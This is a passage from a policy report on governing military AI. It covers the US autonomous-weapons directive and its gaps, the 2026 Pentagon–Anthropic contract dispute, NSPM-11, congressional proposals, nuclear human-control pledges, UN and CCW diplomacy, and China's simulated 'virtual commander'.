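| Safety | The design accounts for risks to non-targets, and test plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and operators' units can get unintended behaviour corrected quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

An approval covers a particular weapon for particular purposes. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again. For example, a drone approved for use against ships at sea can't be used in a city without new approvals. On paper this is a serious check, because three offices with different interests must agree.

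Many weapons do not need senior review. The directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, even if a machine suggested those targets. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, provided that they attack equipment and not people. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are exempt too. All these weapons must still meet the human judgment standard and the testing rules.

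The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon. A drone with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the review, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a way that would have required review. The department's procurement rules are supposed to require a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt. But the people who classify a weapon decide whether the three senior officials see it. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

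In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver removes the review meant to enforce the human judgment standard, though the standard still applies. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the fiscal 2026 defense act, requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of any waiver and explain it within 30 days, by which time the weapon may already be in use.

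### What the reviewers never see

The first approval, required before formal development, comes later than it may sound. Under the directive, formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, a decision point in the Pentagon's procurement process. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation and risk reduction phase. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A laboratory could therefore build a working autonomous drone, and a unit could fly it in an exercise, before the three officials had considered it.

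The directive's general requirements cover design and testing, so this early work is not entirely exempt. Having senior Pentagon officials review every research idea would waste their time, because most ideas never become weapons. But these officials first see a weapon after the department has spent money on it and when a commander is waiting for it. In this respect the American arrangement resembles China's 2018 proposal to ban the use of autonomous weapons but not their development.

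The other gap matters more for command. The directive doesn't apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover headquarters software that merges intelligence, ranks targets and drafts a plan of attack. An American laboratory could build a simulated AI commander like the Chinese one that Chen described without senior approval, because the project would still be at the research stage and the program would probably not count as a weapon.

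Some rules do apply to such software. US targeting doctrine applies to strikes whether or not staff used software to plan them. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the defense secretary adopted in 2020, cover the department's AI in general. Under them, staff should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But no principle requires three senior officials to examine a planning program before a headquarters starts to rely on it.

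To close this gap, Bondar and Mande propose in a CSIS paper to treat the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition, and then changes to regulation, doctrine and training. Writing in Just Security, Noah Tan also sees a gap, the lack of an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, but thinks the Pentagon's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul.

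One advantage of the existing definitions is that they depend on the human's role in selecting targets rather than on how advanced the technology is, which helps explain why they have changed so little since 2012. If they were widened to count a targeting program as a weapon, every substantial change to its algorithms would need new approvals, and developers may update such a program many times a year. Reviewers would either delay the updates or start approving them without much thought. But reviewing each drone separately makes little sense if an unreviewed program assigns targets to all of them.

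Even the wider CSIS definition would leave out an AI commander of human troops. That definition covers programs that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If a program ordered a battalion to attack a town, soldiers would still aim and fire, so the program would not be an autonomous weapon. Neither would software that writes plans for a general to sign. Limiting AI in command would need a different kind of rule, on who may give orders or how much of a plan a machine may write.

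### "Any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon addressed the limits that AI companies place on their products. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. On January 9 he instructed the department to require its vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Association took the order to imply that the Pentagon would also reassess its own restraints.

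Limiting military AI to "lawful" uses does not rule out autonomous weapons, because no US law bans them. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, so a company that accepts the "lawful" limit agrees in advance to uses that a later version of the directive may permit.

Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its existing safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Dario Amodei's stated reason for the weapons safeguard was that current systems were too unreliable, which would no longer apply once the systems became good enough. That reason also can't explain the surveillance safeguard, because a more reliable system would only make surveillance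 more effective.

The government's main reason is that if a company can withdraw a model or limit its use, its executives have some power over military operations, although nobody elected them and they have no place in the chain of command. Bondar and Mande, who do not speak for the administration, raise the same worry about drone software. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS made the related point that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

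This argument is strong on the question of authority, because in most areas of defence a democracy would not want a supplier to decide which operations go ahead. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, because a general's authority to use a model does not make the model reliable. The dispute arose because the law left these uses open. If Congress had already banned fully autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" would have excluded them, and Anthropic's safeguard against them would have been redundant.

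On June 5 President Trump made the government's side of the dispute general policy by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which doesn't name Anthropic. It directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractual limit on use may not give a company that ability, but training a model to refuse certain tasks arguably does.

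The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, which suggests that the White House expected to keep needing some of these companies. The memorandum forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, whereas Anthropic's safeguard had covered domestic mass surveillance, lawful or not. Within days, the privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

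### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* and cancelled the guidance that went with it. It also moved Directive 3000.09 from a ten-year update cycle to a yearly one, starting with the update due within 90 days.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the White House wanted from the new directive. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop can do that, so the definition doesn't require anyone to approve each action in advance. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". The new directive may still keep that standard, but the President has not ordered the Pentagon to keep it.

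The memorandum's definition of the chain of command comes close to a rule against AI commanders. The updated directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. Software is not an individual in the ordinary sense of the word, so it can't be part of that chain. The definition works much like China's principle that the Party commands the gun, and neither limits how much of the work behind an order a machine may do.

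A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent accidents. He worried that a rushed update would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also raised a danger that gets little attention in the debate about definitions, that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops. The host country might then close its bases to American forces. Gallego asked too about "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive doesn't cover. He requested answers by June 26 and told NOTUS the following week that he had not yet heard back.

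Horowitz was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that his office had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid a drone that might attack their own side, but less reason to avoid one that works as intended and leaves people very little to decide.

The 90 days ended on September 3. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The department does not appear to have publicly announced a new version by early December. Either it missed the President's deadline or it has not made the new text public. The congressional defence committees may know which, because the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the secretary to report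 any change to the directive to them within 30 days and give the reasons. The 2023 text remains the latest public evidence of the US rule.

### What the Senate committee proposed

On June 10, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. Most of its AI provisions came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and the Arms Control Association describes it as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons.

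The draft would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and attach conditions to it. Human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its operation. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and the people in charge must receive enough data to monitor it. Taken strictly, these conditions would require a person on the loop of every autonomous weapon, which Directive 3000.09 does not. They could rule out a drone that nobody can reach once jamming has cut its radio link, even though armies want autonomy most in that situation. The Pentagon would probably argue that a link satisfies the law if it works until the enemy jams it.

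Systems would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use these records to find out whether bad data or a bad rule had caused the error. The records would be less useful for detecting operators who comply only in form, because they would show how the machine chose a target but not how carefully the operator checked the choice.

The draft would turn the directive's senior review into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and details of its safety testing to Congress. A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but units have little incentive to report them unless required to. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions.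 The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With so much less money, the office could meet the law's requirements mainly by examining less.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, contributed the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The phrase makes it harder to blame the software after a disaster. But a general who signs a plan without understanding it is also responsible for it, so the phrase alone doesn't guarantee that a human makes a real decision.

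The provision most relevant to command got less attention. According to NOTUS, the draft would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the standard from weapons to planning software, which the directive leaves out, so no one would have to decide whether a planning program is a weapon. It would also carry over the standard's main weakness, because the draft, as NOTUS points out, does not explain what that judgment would look like.

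Nuclear weapons are the only case in which the draft replaces the word "appropriate" with a flat ban on using AI for a decision to use force. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a law in 2023, and the United States had already promised in other forms to keep nuclear use under human control. Because the ban applies to the decision itself, it would not clearly stop software from assessing a warning of attack or recommending a response. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill on June 2 that would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out.

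The House passed its own version of the defence act on July 22, and on December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed. It is unclear whether the Senate's framework survived. The compromise bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and its title on research and testing would be a natural place for the framework. That title has sections on the autonomy of unmanned ships and on the Pentagon's test office, but no section heading there refers to human judgment, autonomous weapons or an incident repository. This is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the framework, since rules on the use of force could be in a later title. As of December 8, none of these provisions was law.

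### Who can change each rule

The United States can remove a rule much more easily from a directive than from a law.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | The defense secretary or the deputy secretary | As soon as the staff have a text and one official signs it | Directive 3000.09 lasted ten years before its reissue; Trump then allowed 90 days for the next version |
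| Presidential memorandum | The President alone | As soon as the President signs | NSPM-11 cancelled the 2024 memorandum after about 20 months |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the President, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Usually months or years | Six months passed between the Senate committee's draft and the compromise text |

A statute overrides the other two. NSPM-11's terms require agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and create no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government. So if Congress required a person to be able to stop every autonomous weapon, neither Trump nor Hegseth could lawfully drop the requirement, though a later Congress could vote to do so.

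So far Congress has used this power mainly to obtain information. Besides the notices of changes and waivers, the fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws, which the Congressional Research Service lists in its primer, all leave the Pentagon free to set the rule itself. They make it harder to keep a revision secret, at least from the committees that receive the notices, but the secretary can still make one without Congress's approval.

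The argument for leaving the details to a directive is that the technology changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be outdated six months after it is adopted. A law that specified, say, how to test a neural network could force the Pentagon to keep using an obsolete test. The principle that a person decides on the use of force doesn't become outdated in the same way. Horowitz had few worries about revising the directive but still thought Congress could "make a difference" by putting that principle into law.

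The Pentagon may be able to work around even a statutory requirement. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a human four-star commander that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Congress must authorize any new combatant command. But Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo in which the project's leaders set a date of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. They wrote that if Congress has not passed the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

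## What have other states, and states jointly, promised?

States have made their clearest promises about nuclear launch. The United States, Britain, France and China have each publicly promised to keep some form of human control over it as AI advances. These promises cover different steps between a warning of attack and a launch, though they sound similar.

### Four governments and the launch decision

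The broadest American wording dates from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2024 the administration turned almost the same words into a prohibition, in a framework that accompanied Biden's national security memorandum on AI. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) explains that agencies could seek a yearly waiver from some of the framework's requirements, but never from its prohibitions.

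Trump's NSPM-11 cancelled the prohibition in June 2026, along with the rest of the guidance accompanying Biden's memorandum. The Pentagon may well apply the same rule in classified nuclear procedures. The posture review was only the policy of the administration that wrote it.

A statute is harder to drop, but the one Congress passed covers less. Under a statement of policy in the fiscal 2025 defence act, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to execute a president's decision. This covers the officers who turn keys and pass on orders. It doesn't mention the people who inform the president, and as a statement of policy it bans no system and punishes nobody. (The Senate committee's flat ban for fiscal 2027 was not yet law on December 8.)

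Britain promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This wording assumes that AI may be used in those systems. In the same year, Britain, France and the United States told the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

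China joined on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024), in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, described this as the first such declaration by the two countries. The declaration was one sentence in an account of the meeting, and the leaders signed no treaty, did not define control and set up no body to follow up. Liang, citing Bloomberg, describes the two as renewing their commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle, but this overstates the declaration, which covers only the decision and not the actions that inform it.

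| Promise | What stays in human hands | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decision | Policy of one administration |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Political control of the weapons | Government policy |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Joint political statement |
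| US framework, October 2024 | Nearly the same as the posture review | Binding on agencies, without waiver, until June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use the weapons | Joint political statement |
| US fiscal 2025 defence act | Human action in executing the President's decision | Law, but only a statement of policy |

The Trump administration and the Chinese government do not appear to have publicly reaffirmed the Lima statement together, though Xi Jinping, who made the promise for China, is still in power. In December 2025, a resolution before the United Nations took note of the statement and urged other states to make similar ones. The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained. Neither vote withdrew the promise, since the resolution also asked for much more.

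### What a human decision leaves to machines

Suppose satellites detect heat that may come from missile launches. Software compares the signal with known rocket plumes, rules out sunlight and forest fires, and reports with 96 percent confidence that 200 missiles are heading for the country's silos. A second program works out which forces will survive, matches them to targets and ranks three responses by expected damage. The president has perhaps ten minutes to decide, and agrees to the first option an adviser reads out.

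All of this is compatible with the Lima statement, because a human decided to use nuclear weapons, even though software had produced the warning that an attack was under way, the list of possible responses and the order in which the president heard them. The president could have refused, but a president who doubts the warning has no independent way to check it in ten minutes and is not shown any option that the software did not generate.

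The three-country wording does better here. Assessing a warning is surely an action "critical to informing" the decision, so human involvement would be required before the president picks up the phone. But the wording doesn't specify how much. An officer who reads the 96 percent off a screen and passes it on is involved, and so is a team that checks the raw signal against an independent radar. What the wording covers also depends on who decides which actions are critical. A program that allocates warheads to targets months earlier may seem like routine staff work, but it determines what the president can order when a warning comes.

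Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, warned in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, that faster operations may endanger human oversight of "not only key decisions, but the plans that support them". He also quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who in March 2026 described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission because it can analyse and interpret vast streams of data. The commander's statement doesn't conflict with any of the American promises, and it doesn't specify whether the data include warnings of attack.

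A total ban on AI would be difficult to apply to systems that already use it. *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024), which covers the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, notes that nuclear command systems already include older AI techniques. The paper's main concern is deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data and its makers often can't explain a particular answer. None of the promises distinguishes deep learning from the older techniques, so a state could replace a well-understood warning program with a deep-learning model without changing its public policy.

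Leaving early warning out of a ban has some merit. If better software recognised false alarms sooner, leaders would have more time and less reason to launch by mistake. A 2021 paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists reliable communication, early warning, decision support and, much more alarmingly, automated retaliation among the possible uses of AI. But the only real nuclear attacks were the two in 1945, and neither involved missiles, so developers have to train and test warning systems on simulations and test launches. Nobody can know, therefore, how well the 96 percent in the example would hold in a war.

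### Perimeter

Russia has made no comparable promise, and it inherited Perimeter, the best-known system for retaliating after a country's leaders are dead. *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) cites Nicholas Thompson's 2009 *Wired* article on this Soviet "doomsday machine". Thompson drew on interviews with former Soviet officials, above all Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system. The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985, when its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they could respond.

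According to Thompson, Perimeter normally stays semi-dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. It then checks seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on home soil. If it finds them, it checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack follow within a period, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down on the assumption that the people entitled to order a response are alive. If the links are down, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker. Those officers can then launch command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast the order to the surviving missiles.

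So people both switch the system on and launch the rockets. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it similarly and adds that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, which the leadership did not build. These accounts rest largely on the memories of people who had worked in the Soviet system and wanted others to understand it, and may be accurate for 1985 but out of date for 2026. A Russian missile commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not published how the present version works or whether anyone has added AI to it. The original did not need AI, because a list of if-then conditions was enough.

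Yarynich thought Perimeter made the world safer. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. Without it, he would have felt pressure to launch before the missiles arrived. It's a serious argument, but it depends on the sensors working in a war and on the officers in the bunker judging the situation correctly after the chain of command above them has collapsed.

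If the published description is accurate, Perimeter would satisfy the Lima wording, because a human decides to launch. It fits the three-country wording less well, because the officers have little to go on besides the system's output that the country is under nuclear attack and its leaders are dead. Its most striking feature for command is that it determines when authority passes from the head of state to a duty officer, though it never holds that authority itself. In any other setting, that decision would belong to a government.

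North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may mean only that officers have orders to fire without waiting for Kim Jong Un, and no public evidence shows that a machine would launch the strike. India's 2003 nuclear doctrine lets only the civilian political leadership authorize retaliation. Like China's principle that the Party commands the gun, this rule sets out who may decide but doesn't mention AI.

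### National positions on conventional force

Governments promise less about other weapons, and in looser terms. The table draws on Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2019 speech by the French defence minister Florence Parly, NATO's 2021 AI strategy, and positions that Russia, Israel and India have taken in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

| | Position | What it leaves room for |
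|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Limits that a person sets before launch, with nobody watching afterwards |
| France | Refuses to entrust "the decision of life or death" to a machine that acts fully autonomously and escapes all human control | Weapons that are only partly autonomous |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" for AI applications | Any human role for which somebody answers |
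| Russia | Existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and states should choose their own forms of human control | Whatever form of control Russia chooses |
| Israel | Human judgment is part of the process throughout a weapon's life | Judgment at the design stage or at launch |
| India | Existing humanitarian law applies, and a binding treaty would be premature | Any lawful use |

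Britain also states that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. This position depends on the word "fully", as the French one does, although it sounds like the strictest in the table. Under British policy, a drone that hunts for tanks counts as having had human involvement if an officer chose the area and period. Like China's definition of unacceptable weapons, Parly's formula rules out a machine only if it meets more than one condition, although France requires far fewer than China.

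NATO took the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" almost directly from the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. Shared wording helps allies work together, but it also means that any weakness in the American standard is now in NATO's too. The NATO principles are more useful than the others on the question of command because they cover AI applications in general, including planning software at a headquarters, whereas the Geneva positions concern weapons.

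Russia is the most candid about weighing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, which every other government in the table presumably does too. It argued in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance the two, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Summits with fewer and fewer signatures

The United States tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented a first version in February 2023 and issued the final one that November. Endorsing states accept that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, that staff should test systems and train on them, and that people should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding. The Congressional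 Research Service counted 58 endorsing states in November 2024, and neither China nor Russia was among them.

The first version also asked states to keep human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, repeating the wording that Britain, France and the United States had used in 2022. The final version left out this commitment, the only one about nuclear weapons, and more governments could endorse the text as a result.

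A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which restored the nuclear wording. The United States supported it, but China declined, two months before Xi agreed to the narrower sentence in Lima. The timing suggests that China did not object to human control of the launch decision itself. It may have disliked the promise to involve humans in everything that informs the decision, or the fact that American allies had drafted the text.

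At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the text. The United States and China did not. The commitments were modest. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command and asked states to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants responsible limits but none wants to bind itself while its rivals race ahead.

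The summits thus lost the two countries whose behaviour matters most, in different years. China left when the text became more specific. The United States left after a change of president, although the text contained little that its own directive on autonomous weapons doesn't already require. Hostility to international rules on AI therefore explains its absence better than a plan to do what the text discouraged.

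### Three votes in New York

UN General Assembly votes support that explanation. On December 1, 2025, the Assembly adopted three resolutions on the subject. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that opposed each one, as well as those that abstained on the resolutions on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons.

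| Subject of the resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Apparently for | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

(China is not on the list of states that opposed or abstained on the general resolution, so it either voted for it or was absent.)

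The United States opposed the general resolution, which did little more than arrange a meeting, although it had voted for a similar one a year earlier. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's argument that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". This objection is to the UN's role, so it would apply to almost any UN resolution on AI, however mild.

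The nuclear vote is more puzzling, because Britain and France joined the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea in voting against a text whose central demand was human control. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. None of the nine nuclear powers voted for the text, although four had promised something close to what it demanded.

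The explanation is probably that the text went much further than the Lima statement. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems". That covers all the sensors, computers and radio links in those systems, whereas the Lima statement covers one decision. The Assembly also urges the nuclear states to publish doctrines that put the principle into practice, and to tell other governments how they implement it. A government could intend to keep people in charge of launch and still refuse to describe its command system to potential enemies.

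Still, a state that already met the resolution's demand would have given up almost nothing by voting yes. The resolution asks for information only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The preamble even credits China, the United States, France and Britain with their existing promises. It attributes the three-country wording to France and Britain alone, though the United States had also endorsed it in 2022. This may be a drafting accident, or the Trump administration may no longer have wanted to be associated with the phrase.

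The resolution's supporters have kept pressing for human control without the nuclear powers. On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons ended their first review conference by calling on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the 2025 resolution as a cautious step that will be limited by rivalry and by this division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

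The general resolution's meeting took place in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first under UN auspices on military AI and its implications for international security. Unlike the older talks on autonomous weapons, this forum can consider headquarters software and planning tools. Participants exchanged views but made no commitments.

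### One verb in Geneva

The best chance of a binding rule came in the week of November 16, 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their seventh review conference. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate for those negotiations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text.

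*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account relies on delegates' reports from closed meetings. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. Overnight it became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.

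At about 2 a.m., the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. The parties adopted that version on Saturday, November 21.

An expert group will therefore work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the glass as "half full or half empty" in the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree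 to more talks* (2026). The pessimistic view is stronger, because the group had already discussed the subject for years and was given two more without instruction on the point that had divided it.

Because the decision was made by consensus, no votes were recorded. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was sufficient. Like Løvold and the Associated Press, JURIST names those two countries as the main obstacles and doesn't mention China. That fits China's habit of supporting, in principle, a treaty on weapons that hardly anyone would build, which let it avoid blame for an outcome that does it no harm.

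Even the mandate that the seven states wanted would have covered only weapons, so it, like China's proposal, would have left out AI commanders. The clearest international text on nuclear command is a resolution that no nuclear power supported. The nearest equivalent for conventional command is a document that 35 states signed in A Coruña, which encourages clear chains of command.

None of the texts adopted so far has an inspection system. The nuclear resolution calls for voluntary reports, the A Coruña declaration encourages states to share information, and the Lima statement has no procedure for either government to check whether the other is complying.

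## What has the Chinese military built while saying that humans command?

The Chinese military has designed software for much of the work of command, from sorting battlefield reports to directing a whole simulated campaign. How much of it real units use is hard to establish. In 2024 Stokes found little open information about AI systems in service with the PLA, partly because satellites can't photograph software as they can missiles. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far AI has spread through China's current forces. Outsiders rely on technical papers, tenders, trade shows and newspaper reports, all of which can make a project look closer to use than it is.

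### The commander in Shijiazhuang

The AI commander that Chen reported on in June 2024 belongs to the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. A team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing calls it a "virtual commander". In computer war games, it plays the top commander of a joint campaign, in which several branches of the armed forces fight together.

The team wanted an AI commander because generals are scarce. The PLA tests its war plans in simulations, and a campaign-level simulation often needs a human commander to react to unexpected events, according to CASAWI's *WORLD’S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, a reworded copy of Chen's article. Planners who want to run a plan 500 times with small changes in the weather or the enemy's moves can't ask a general to sit through every run. Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), in *Virtual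 commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, call this the bottleneck of "man-not-in-loop" experiments, which run from start to finish without people. The "loop" here is the simulation, not the approval of a real strike.

Jia and colleagues based the program on naturalistic decision-making, a psychological theory of how experienced people decide under time pressure. According to the theory, a fire chief at a burning building recognises the kind of fire, remembers what worked before and chooses a plan that seems good enough, without listing and comparing every option.

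The virtual commander works in a similar way. If a simulated landing force loses the port it relies on for supplies, the program searches its store of decision knowledge for a similar situation, adapts what it finds into a workable plan and gives the orders to the simulated units. It settles for a satisfactory plan because a human commander with little time would do the same. It also adjusts after victories and defeats.

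The researchers also gave the program a default temperament, that of a calm, experienced strategist who doesn't act on impulse, which users can change. CASAWI illustrates the options with two famous Chinese generals, Peng Dehuai, who took risks, and Lin Biao, who avoided them. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* turns these examples into a feature of the program, which it describes as having "various avatars" that mimic such generals.

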